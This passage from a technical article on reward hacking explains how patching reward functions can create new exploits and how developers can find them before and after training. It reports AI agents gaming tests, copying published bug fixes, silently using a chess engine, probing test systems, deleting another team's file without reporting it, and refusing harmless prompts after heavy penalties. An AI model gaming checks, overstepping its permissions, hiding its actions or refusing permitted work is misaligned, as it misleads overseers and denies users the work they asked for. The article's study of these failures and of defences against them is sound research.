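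GPU code is also easier to patch than a set of regulations, because a program can record which kernels run, how long they take and whether the output is right. SocioHack's patches were only written descriptions of forbidden schemes.

A reward that no longer produces hacks with one learning algorithm may still produce them with another. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues studied the common practice of adjusting a reward until an agent performs well. Their experiments showed that designers can overfit a reward to a particular learning algorithm and its settings, so that it works less well with others, and they saw experts do this when designing rewards. The experts also tended to judge each action by itself, although the agent maximises its total reward, and the bicycle's one-sided bonus had the same fault.

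Patching one exploit at a time is a form of trial and error, and it can overfit. A developer who stops patching when the hacking stops has a reward that works for one policy's habits and abilities. The ban on "try", "except" and "pass" matched the code that one small model happened to write. Training a stronger model revealed a different exploit, and changing the random seed or training for longer might do the same. A developer should therefore repeat the training with each new model before relying on the patched reward for it, even if the old model has stopped hacking.

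## Finding second-order exploits before release

Repeating a large training run after every patch is expensive. Reinforcement learning cost $2.6 million for one of the two language models described in Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) and $0.9 million for the other. Developers can look for new exploits much more cheaply before training starts, although some exploits appear only in a long run.

### Scoring simple bad policies

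Every term in a reward function encourages some behaviour, and the easiest way to increase the reward may not be the one the designers intended. For example, a model can avoid a penalty for wrong answers by not answering, or reduce a per-token penalty by stopping early. These behaviours are so simple that a developer can calculate their reward before training.

Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions, and each user suggests an answer that is right half the time. An honest answer takes 500 tokens and is right 80% of the time, while a one-word guess is right 60% of the time. Originally, correct answers score 1 and everything else scores 0. The developer is considering three patches, which would subtract 3 points for a wrong answer, 0.0003 for each token, and 0.2 for agreeing with the user. An answer that reaches the length cap scores 0, with no token penalty.

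| Behaviour | Original reward | Penalty for wrong answers | Price per token | Penalty for agreeing | All three patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest answer | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.70 | −0.05 |
| Always refuse | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| One-word guess | 0.60 | −0.60 | 0.60 | 0.50 | −0.70 |
| Run to the length cap | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Always disagree | 0.50 | −1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | −1.00 |

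Honest answers earn the most reward with any one or two of the three patches, so a developer who tested the patches one at a time would have approved them all. With all three, the policy earns more by refusing every question or by never finishing an answer. Neither behaviour earns more than honest answers under the original reward, so by the removal test the patches create both exploits.

The calculation also suggests applying the 0.2 penalty for agreeing only when the user is wrong. This would lower the average penalty on an honest policy from 0.10 to 0.02, and honest answers would again earn a reward of 0.03. That margin is small, and the average obscures results on harder questions. By the threshold formula for abstention, the penalty for wrong answers alone makes answering worthwhile above 75% accuracy. All three patches together raise this threshold to 81%, which the developer may not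 have intended.

The result depends on the prompts as well as the reward. If the training data contained only mistaken users, always disagreeing would earn 1.00 under the three patches and honest answers would earn 0.01.

In 2021, Knox and colleagues proposed similar sanity checks for the rewards used to train self-driving cars. One check compares how the reward ranks a few simple outcomes, such as a crash, a parked car and a completed trip, with how people rank them. Another finds the level of risk at which a risky choice and a safe one earn the same reward on average. If a completed trip earns 10, staying parked earns 0 and a crash loses 90, driving scores better on average than staying parked at any crash risk below 10%. This reward ranks the three outcomes correctly, but no passenger would accept a crash risk close to 10%. Other checks look for loopholes and for signs that the designers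 arrived at the reward by trial and error.

The same arithmetic can show that a formula is safe. Xiaomi deducts reward for length only from successful rollouts, and only on prompts that the policy solves often enough. The deduction grows as a rollout exceeds a reference length taken from the successful rollouts for the same prompt, up to a set maximum. As long as that maximum is below the reward for success, even a long success earns more than a short failure. If the two were equal, the longest successes would earn no more than failures.

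When the grader is a neural network, nobody can calculate its scores by hand, so the developer has to run the bad answers through it. Zhao and colleagues ran this kind of check with ten empty responses.

### Sampling before training

Hand-written policies cover only the tricks that the developer has thought of. Best-of-*n* sampling can turn up others. A program draws *n* answers to each prompt from the current model, scores them with the patched reward and keeps the highest-scoring one. The developer then reads the selected answers and compares them with those selected by the old reward. If the patched reward selects more refusals or more answers without working, training on it will probably push the policy toward them.

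Sampling finds only behaviour that the model already shows fairly often. With 128 answers to each of 500 prompts, a trick the model uses once in 1,000 answers would appear about 64 times. One it uses once in a million would probably not appear at all. A training run of five million rollouts would produce the rarer trick about five times, and could then start to reinforce it.

Sampling also stays close to the starting model. Picking the best of 128 answers gives a KL divergence of at most

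log 128 − 127/128 ≈ 3.9

whereas Xu and colleagues' summariser reached 192.6 when it trained against an ordinary reward model without a KL penalty. Some exploits don't show in the text at all. A policy that collects reward from negative KL estimates does so by changing its probabilities, and before training these are identical to the reference policy's.

### How long a trial run has to be

A short training run goes further than sampling, because the policy can build on whatever earned reward in the previous step. The exploits described in earlier sections took very different amounts of training to appear:

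| Exploit | When it appeared |
|---|---|
| Plans without solutions, when training added up step scores | Step 25 |
| The quickest case of a policy exploiting a biased rubric judge | By step 68 |
| Programs that replaced the real test | Steps 80 to 100 |
| Empty replies, when training used the lowest step score | About step 270 |
| The slowest cases with a biased rubric judge | After more than 400 steps |
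| Gibberish that fooled a fine-tuned verifier | About 450 iterations |

Steps differ in size between experiments, so the table gives only a rough comparison. Still, a 100-step trial would have missed half of these exploits. A trial can also end at a misleading moment. For example, a 20-step trial would have ended during the lull before Wu and Tang's models went back to hacking.

Some kinds of hack seem to need more training than others to appear. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) compared three kinds of hack while training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Gaming of coding tests increased rapidly early in training, and true performance fell below its starting level. With sycophancy, the proxy reward and true performance rose together until they separated late in training. A short trial would therefore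 have caught the gaming of coding tests but missed the sycophancy.

Running the trial on a small model can save money, but the model may be too weak to find the exploit. In the GPU project described earlier, partial kernels were reported only after the team switched to a stronger model.

### An agent that looks for loopholes

Xiaomi used a separate AI agent to search for exploits. In many of the company's training tasks, the policy has to fix a bug in a public software project, and it had learned to look up the published fix. In one case it installed a newer release of the software and read the corrected code. In another it downloaded the current version of the file from GitHub.

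Xiaomi patched the environments by cutting off the network and deleting build logs, leftover patches and any project history from after the bug report. It then set a "hack agent" to look for remaining ways to cheat. The agent started from routes that earlier experiments had revealed, such as cached files and preinstalled copies of the project, and also searched for new ones. It found many exploits that Xiaomi had not seen during training and that the clean-up did not cover. Xiaomi extended the clean-up and ran the agent again, which exposed further weaknesses. It repeated this until the agent could not find a successful exploit in any environment.

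Because the agent searches the environment again after each repair, it can find displaced exploits before the policy does. But meeting the stopping rule shows only that this agent could find no more exploits. In SocioHack, even a policy in training found just 61% of the known loopholes in real rules. The search was also limited to ways of passing without doing the work, so it would not reveal that a new penalty had made refusing a better way to get reward. To find that kind of exploit, the developer would have to tell the agent to maximise the whole patched reward and count any high score without useful work as a success.

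Xiaomi kept checking for hacks during training, because an improving policy may find shortcuts that the agent missed. It reviewed rollouts regularly, and a grader set the reward for confirmed hacks to zero. Confirmed hacks stayed below 2% of rollouts throughout. With about 25,000 rollouts per step, that could still mean almost 500 hacks in a single step, and the figure excludes any hacks the grader failed to confirm.

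Patching a test can also make it too strict, so Xiaomi checked its coding tests for both loopholes and excessive strictness. An agent attempted each task four times, and a second agent judged the solutions against the task description. A wrong solution that passed suggested a loophole, while a correct one that failed suggested that the tests checked for something the description did not require.

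### Adversarial Reward Auditing

Beigi and colleagues bring a similar search into training on human preferences. Before the main run, they train two networks against a frozen reward model:

- The Hacker is a language model. It earns the reward model's score, and loses reward when its answers look suspicious to the Auditor.
- The Auditor is a classifier that reads the reward model's internal activity and estimates the probability that an answer is genuine. It learns from answers that people preferred and from Hacker answers that scored higher than those without resembling them in the reward model's internal activity.

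The Auditor also keeps practising on old Hacker answers that fooled it, so that it does not forget earlier tricks. The real policy then trains with the reward

score × (probability that the answer is genuine)^γ

where γ sets how severe the reduction is. In a test on 500 genuine answers and 500 exploits with equally high scores, the Auditor's average estimate was 0.89 for the genuine answers and 0.21 for the exploits. With γ at 2, an answer at the first average keeps 79% of its reward and one at the second keeps 4%.

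The results for the Llama model were:

| Measure | Before reinforcement learning | Ordinary reward | With a KL penalty | Reward model retrained on the Hacker's answers | Adversarial Reward Auditing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 34.1% | 67.6% | 53.8% | 43.1% | 36.4% |
| Helpfulness score | 44.8 | 79.2 | 70.1 | 70.4 | 78.6 |
| Average answer length in tokens | 142 | 341 | 261 | 184 | 157 |
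| Programs that gamed the tests | 3.8% | 56.9% | 43.7% | 32.3% | 18.4% |
| Programs that passed hidden tests | 31.6% | 37.1% | 34.8% | 36.8% | 38.4% |

Auditing removed most of the sycophancy and padding with almost no loss of helpfulness, but nearly a fifth of programs still gamed the tests. Retraining the reward model on the Hacker's answers, the usual kind of patch, did worse than auditing on every measure. Beigi and colleagues conclude that a policy can eventually get around a one-off fix, while the Auditor keeps checking each answer.

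However, the Auditor is also fixed before the main run begins. How well it detects an unfamiliar exploit depends on the kind of exploit. An Auditor trained on sycophancy was fairly good at recognising padding, and vice versa, but transfer to or from test gaming was only slightly better than chance. If a patch pushed the policy towards a hack very different from those the Auditor was trained on, the Auditor might not detect it.

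The check on simple bad policies should also cover the reward formula, which works when scores are positive but can fail when they are negative. If a reward model scores a poor answer at −2 and the Auditor's estimate for it is 0.2, the formula with γ = 2 raises its reward to −0.08. The policy would then gain by making its bad answers look like exploits. Shifting all the scores above zero would prevent this.

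### Working backwards from a trained model

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, present a method for use after training. It needs only the outputs of the model before and after reinforcement learning, and infers from the difference what the training must have rewarded:

1. A network sees five replies to the same prompt, four from the original model and one from the trained model. It learns to give the trained model's reply the highest score, and this score serves as an estimate of the reward.
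2. A second network breaks the score into many features. Researchers find out what a feature stands for by looking at the text that activates it most.
3. The developer supplies between 100 and 500 known hacks. Features that add unusually much to the score of these examples become suspects.
4. Further training stops rewarding the suspect features, or penalises them.

In tests with five known reward models, the reconstructed reward had a rank correlation of 0.81 to 0.89 with the real one. Beigi and colleagues then applied the method to a model that had become too cautious. They found 19 suspect features, which fell into three groups: standard refusals, hedging and stock safety phrases.

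The method requires known hacks, which is a serious limit because second-order exploits are often unexpected. The developer must also have already paid for the training run before using it. One might adapt the method by comparing a model trained with a patch to one trained without it, instead of to the original model. In principle, the reconstructed reward would then show what the patch had added, and a developer could check its strongest features for anything unexpected.

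### Measuring the fault and its opposite

Since a patch can replace one fault with the opposite one, a developer needs to measure both. The experiment on excessive caution did so by counting refusals of harmless and harmful prompts:

| Training | Refusals of harmless prompts | Refusals of harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 23.4% | 89.8% |
| Heavier KL penalty | 18.2% | 88.2% |
| IR³, with a penalty on suspect features | 8.2% | 91.2% |

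From the first column alone, two repairs would appear successful. The second column shows that the KL penalty removed some needless refusals by making the model slightly more willing to answer everything.

By this standard, the test of Adversarial Reward Auditing is incomplete because its sycophancy benchmark includes only users who object to correct answers. The helpfulness score makes it less likely that the model had learned to resist valid corrections too, but does not rule it out.

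*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) describes a repair that passes a paired test. The benchmark sets AI agents tasks in which they can take shortcuts, such as reading answers from a file meant for the grader. Restricting file access and tightening the checks cut cheating from 6.5% to 0.8% of runs. The share of tasks completed correctly barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. The models had already been trained, so the result does not show what a policy would learn by training in the repaired environment.

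Both measurements should start before training, because the model may already be prone to reward hacking. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) adapted a classic set of reinforcement learning safety tasks for language models and found that models gamed the tasks without being trained on them. Without a baseline, a developer could blame a patch for reward hacking that was present before it.

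A single training run can also miss an exploit. Doubling the penalty ruined the policy in 40% of Wong and colleagues' runs, so a developer who trained once would have had a 60% chance of missing the problem. That chance falls to 22% with three random seeds and to 0.6% with ten. Ten runs of Xiaomi's larger model would cost $26 million, so repeated runs are realistic mainly for smaller models, which may not learn the same exploits.

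### What a low cheating rate leaves out

Outside testers can check the finished model. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI safety company launched in December 2026, includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It reports the share of runs with cheating, averaged over 25 scenarios. Gray Swan had tested 20 models, including these:

| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
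|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The last figure comes from a news report, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), which also describes what counts as cheating. An agent cheats if it tampers with the scorer, reaches a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crosses a boundary it should respect. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion.

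A low rate is good evidence that a model rarely cheats on tasks like these. It is weak evidence about whether the model refuses needlessly, answers vaguely or contradicts users who are right, which patches tend to reward, because none of these behaviours fits the three kinds of cheating. A model that declined every task would presumably score 0%. A model damaged by heavy penalties for cheating could therefore get an excellent result. Gray Swan tests sycophancy separately, and a developer would also need a test of over-refusal.

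Outside testers also cannot run the removal test, because they do not have the developer's reward or a version of the model trained without the patch.

Models may also cheat more on harder tasks. Thaman tested 13 models, all older than those in the table above. Two Claude models never cheated on the standard tasks but cheated in 1.8% and 1.2% of runs on harder versions. Chance could explain either increase, but none of the 13 models cheated less on the harder versions. Thaman also warns that the measured rates are lower bounds, because a program identifies cheating by fixed rules and could miss a new kind of exploit.

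### How the wording changes the result

A measured rate also depends on how the model interpreted the task. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, repeated a test in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra plays chess against a strong program. The prompt described the test as an evaluation of "your ability to play chess". In all 20 games, Astra used a chess engine to choose its moves and never mentioned this in its final output. It won 19 games and drew one.

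Hoang then added a short file that defined "your own ability" as the model's own knowledge, understanding and reasoning. The file did not mention engines. Astra played five games without using the engine and lost them all. After trying 41 other versions of the prompt, Hoang ran fresh tests of the five most promising. Astra used the engine in 1 of 10 games when asked about its "own reasoning" instead of its ability, and in 3 of 10 when the file said only "Your own knowledge".

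Hoang concludes that the original result is weak evidence that Astra knowingly broke a rule. One reader, Brendan Long, replied that users need to know beforehand whether a model will do what they mean, and cannot try dozens of phrasings to find out. Both points seem right, but the second matters more to someone deciding whether to trust a model. A developer comparing models with and without a patch to the reward should use the same prompts for both and try several wordings. Otherwise the developer may confuse the effect of a clearer prompt with the effect of the patch.

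The clearer prompt also did not change the reward. Only wins earned a reward, and Astra lost every game when the prompt included the definition. If a developer used this task for training, GRPO would strongly reinforce a lone engine-assisted win, however clear the prompt was. Training could therefore undo the change that the definition made in the finished model's behavior.

Instructions do not always help. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks with no rule against cheating, a simple rule, or a strict one that listed forbidden behaviour. Cheating fell from 33.0% without a rule to 8.5% with the strict one, but it rose in four models. The total of 1,518 attempts works out at one per model, task and prompt, so one or two tasks could account for the rise in a single model. Cheating also shifted from searching the web for solutions towards probing the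 systems that ran the test. As with the coding models that moved from hardcoding to tampering, the rule may have reduced web searching more than probing. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) includes an older result in which the hacking rate was 80% with the original prompt and 95% when the prompt asked for methods that the task's designer had probably intended.

### Matching checks to patches

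For each kind of patch, the table lists a check that would probably have caught its main exploit. These checks were identified in hindsight. It is easy to think of scoring gibberish after learning that a policy submitted it, but the next exploit may require a check that nobody has listed.

| Patch | Exploit | Check that would probably have caught it |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | Reward from negative estimates | Trial run with an alarm for estimates below zero |
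| Price per token | Short answers without the necessary working | Ask the untrained model for very short answers and score them |
| Exempting cut-off answers | Never finishing an answer that is going wrong | Score "run to the length cap" |
| Penalty for harmful or false answers | Refusing or abstaining | Score "always refuse", then measure refusals of harmless and harmful prompts |
| Correction for sycophancy | Contradicting users who are right | Score "always disagree" on data that includes users who are right |
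| Language model as verifier | Symbols, stock phrases and gibberish | Score answers without content, then run a long trial |
| Several reward models | Answers that all of them overrate | Show the best-of-*n* winners to human judges |
| Scores for each step | Padding, plans without solutions and empty replies | Score padded, unfinished and empty solutions |
| Rubric | Long answers with more claims, some of them false | Compare answers from a trial run without showing the judge the rubric |
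| Penalty for detected cheating | Hacks that the monitor misses | Hack agent that tries to evade the monitor, and several seeds |
| Closing a single loophole | The next loophole | Hack agent, run again after every repair |
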